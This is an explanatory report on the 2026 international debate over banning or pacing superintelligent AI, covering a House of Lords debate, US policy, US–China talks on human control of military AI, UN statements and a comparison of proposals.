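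It is hard to see how a government could gain from AI it cannot control. But a government that builds ASI will usually expect to control it, and the two men's argument has to change that expectation. Suppose a government thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as keeping control would be good. Building ASI then looks worthwhile if it puts its chance of keeping control above 90 per cent, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal. If it puts the chance at zero, it has no reason to build ASI even if a rival is trying to. Between those figures, fear of a rival may lead it to accept worse odds, because it would rather take the risk with its own engineers than with someone else's.

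Lord Markham took the risks seriously, but thought the first to build superintelligence would probably take everything. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West doing so. Browne can answer that the winner would be the system itself. Miotti adds that the restraint he wants would not be one-sided, because an American ban would come with efforts to stop everyone else. His answer depends on deterrence, which brings the danger that a government could use superintelligence as a pretext for war.

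Both men ask for national bans and an agreement between states. Neither calls in these articles for a crime that any country could prosecute.

### The House of Lords, January 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer with support from ControlAI, asked the government on 29 January whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He reminded peers that states had agreed a nuclear arms treaty in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and banned chemical weapons in the 1990s. He also recalled that the Warnock committee had recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos for research. Another peer said embryos could survive for only two days at the time. Britain could again set a limit before the technology reached it. Hunt added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos the previous week that he would support a pause if every other company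 and country joined in.

Several peers agreed with Hunt. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium the only safe way forward, and Strasburger said the only hope was a moratorium combined with binding regulation. Others shared Hunt's fears but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump's government would probably obstruct it. Tarassenko had concluded, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that it would be unenforceable. He suggested legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing.

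Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium and would not speculate about legislation. She said that existing regulators would continue to supervise most AI where people use it. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and described a £15 million research programme on keeping AI safe and under control. She also argued that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI, which is nearly the opposite of Hunt's position.

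In September, after the debate, more than 70 parliamentarians from different parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill, according to Miotti.

### Washington refuses to slow down

Trump's opposition to international control of AI became more explicit during the autumn. On 19 September he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Three days later he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). He has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But in November he told an audience in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree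 on human control of military SI*.

The US government prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and breaking it is not an offence.

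Congress may soon take a different view. The Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, a House sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, urged them to start the new Congress by pausing advanced AI development and banning ASI, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. If it passes, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

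### The American and Chinese dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments did agree to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general rather than ASI specifically, and said that both leaders would use the term this way, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

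The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in a speech on 10 November that they would cover ways to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

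Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never launch a major military operation on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chinese state media said Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

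The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Browne and Miotti want both governments to see ASI itself as the danger, but Bessent's remark suggests that Washington is still more worried about who has the better AI.

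### The United Nations, from New York to Bridgetown

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In his last address there as Secretary-General, Guterres called for "responsible pacing".

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators proper access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also suggest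 that UN members explore a new institution to set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not specify those levels. The signatories do not ask for a pause, a ban or a criminal offence. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign. According to Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 32 states had joined by late November.

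France has its own statement, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a condition could put real pressure on a foreign laboratory without any government claiming the right to try its staff.

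Talks in Geneva in November also showed how hard it is to make such commitments binding. After a week discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control, governments agreed on the 21st only to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger terms. Governments had already been discussing the subject for more than a decade. These weapons are easier to define than ASI, and some armies are reportedly using them already, so a treaty on ASI could take at least as long unless an accident frightened governments into moving faster.

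Two days later Guterres and Mottley closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. They urged governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Gill had explained beforehand that this would be a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation". Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the plan, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

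### Support for pacing, a ban or a crime

The people who want to rein in superintelligence have quite different demands, though news reports often treat them as one movement. A government can accept the mildest of these demands while opposing the rest.

| Position | What it would require | Who had backed it by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and pacing | Testing, shared standards and incident reports; for some supporters, slower development | Guterres, who asked for pacing; signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call, who asked for safeguards but no slowdown |
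| A treaty ban on ASI | Governments prohibit ASI at home and work to prevent it abroad | Browne, Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians, and Sanders, Casar and Ansari in Congress |
| A universal crime | Any state could prosecute a developer, wherever the work took place | Absent from the Finnish and Norwegian call and from the American and British bills |

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a typical reason for signing the September call. He wants his country to benefit from AI, and thinks safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. This does not commit him to stopping ASI, let alone to arresting a visiting laboratory director.

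Even some campaigners who want criminal penalties would put them in ordinary national law. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the UN speeches by asking every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous work and make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. Each government would enforce this in its own courts, and executives would be liable only after the harm had occurred. A universal offence of unsafe AI development would also let other countries' courts prosecute, and it would apply before anyone was harmed. A government would have to defend each of these differences separately.
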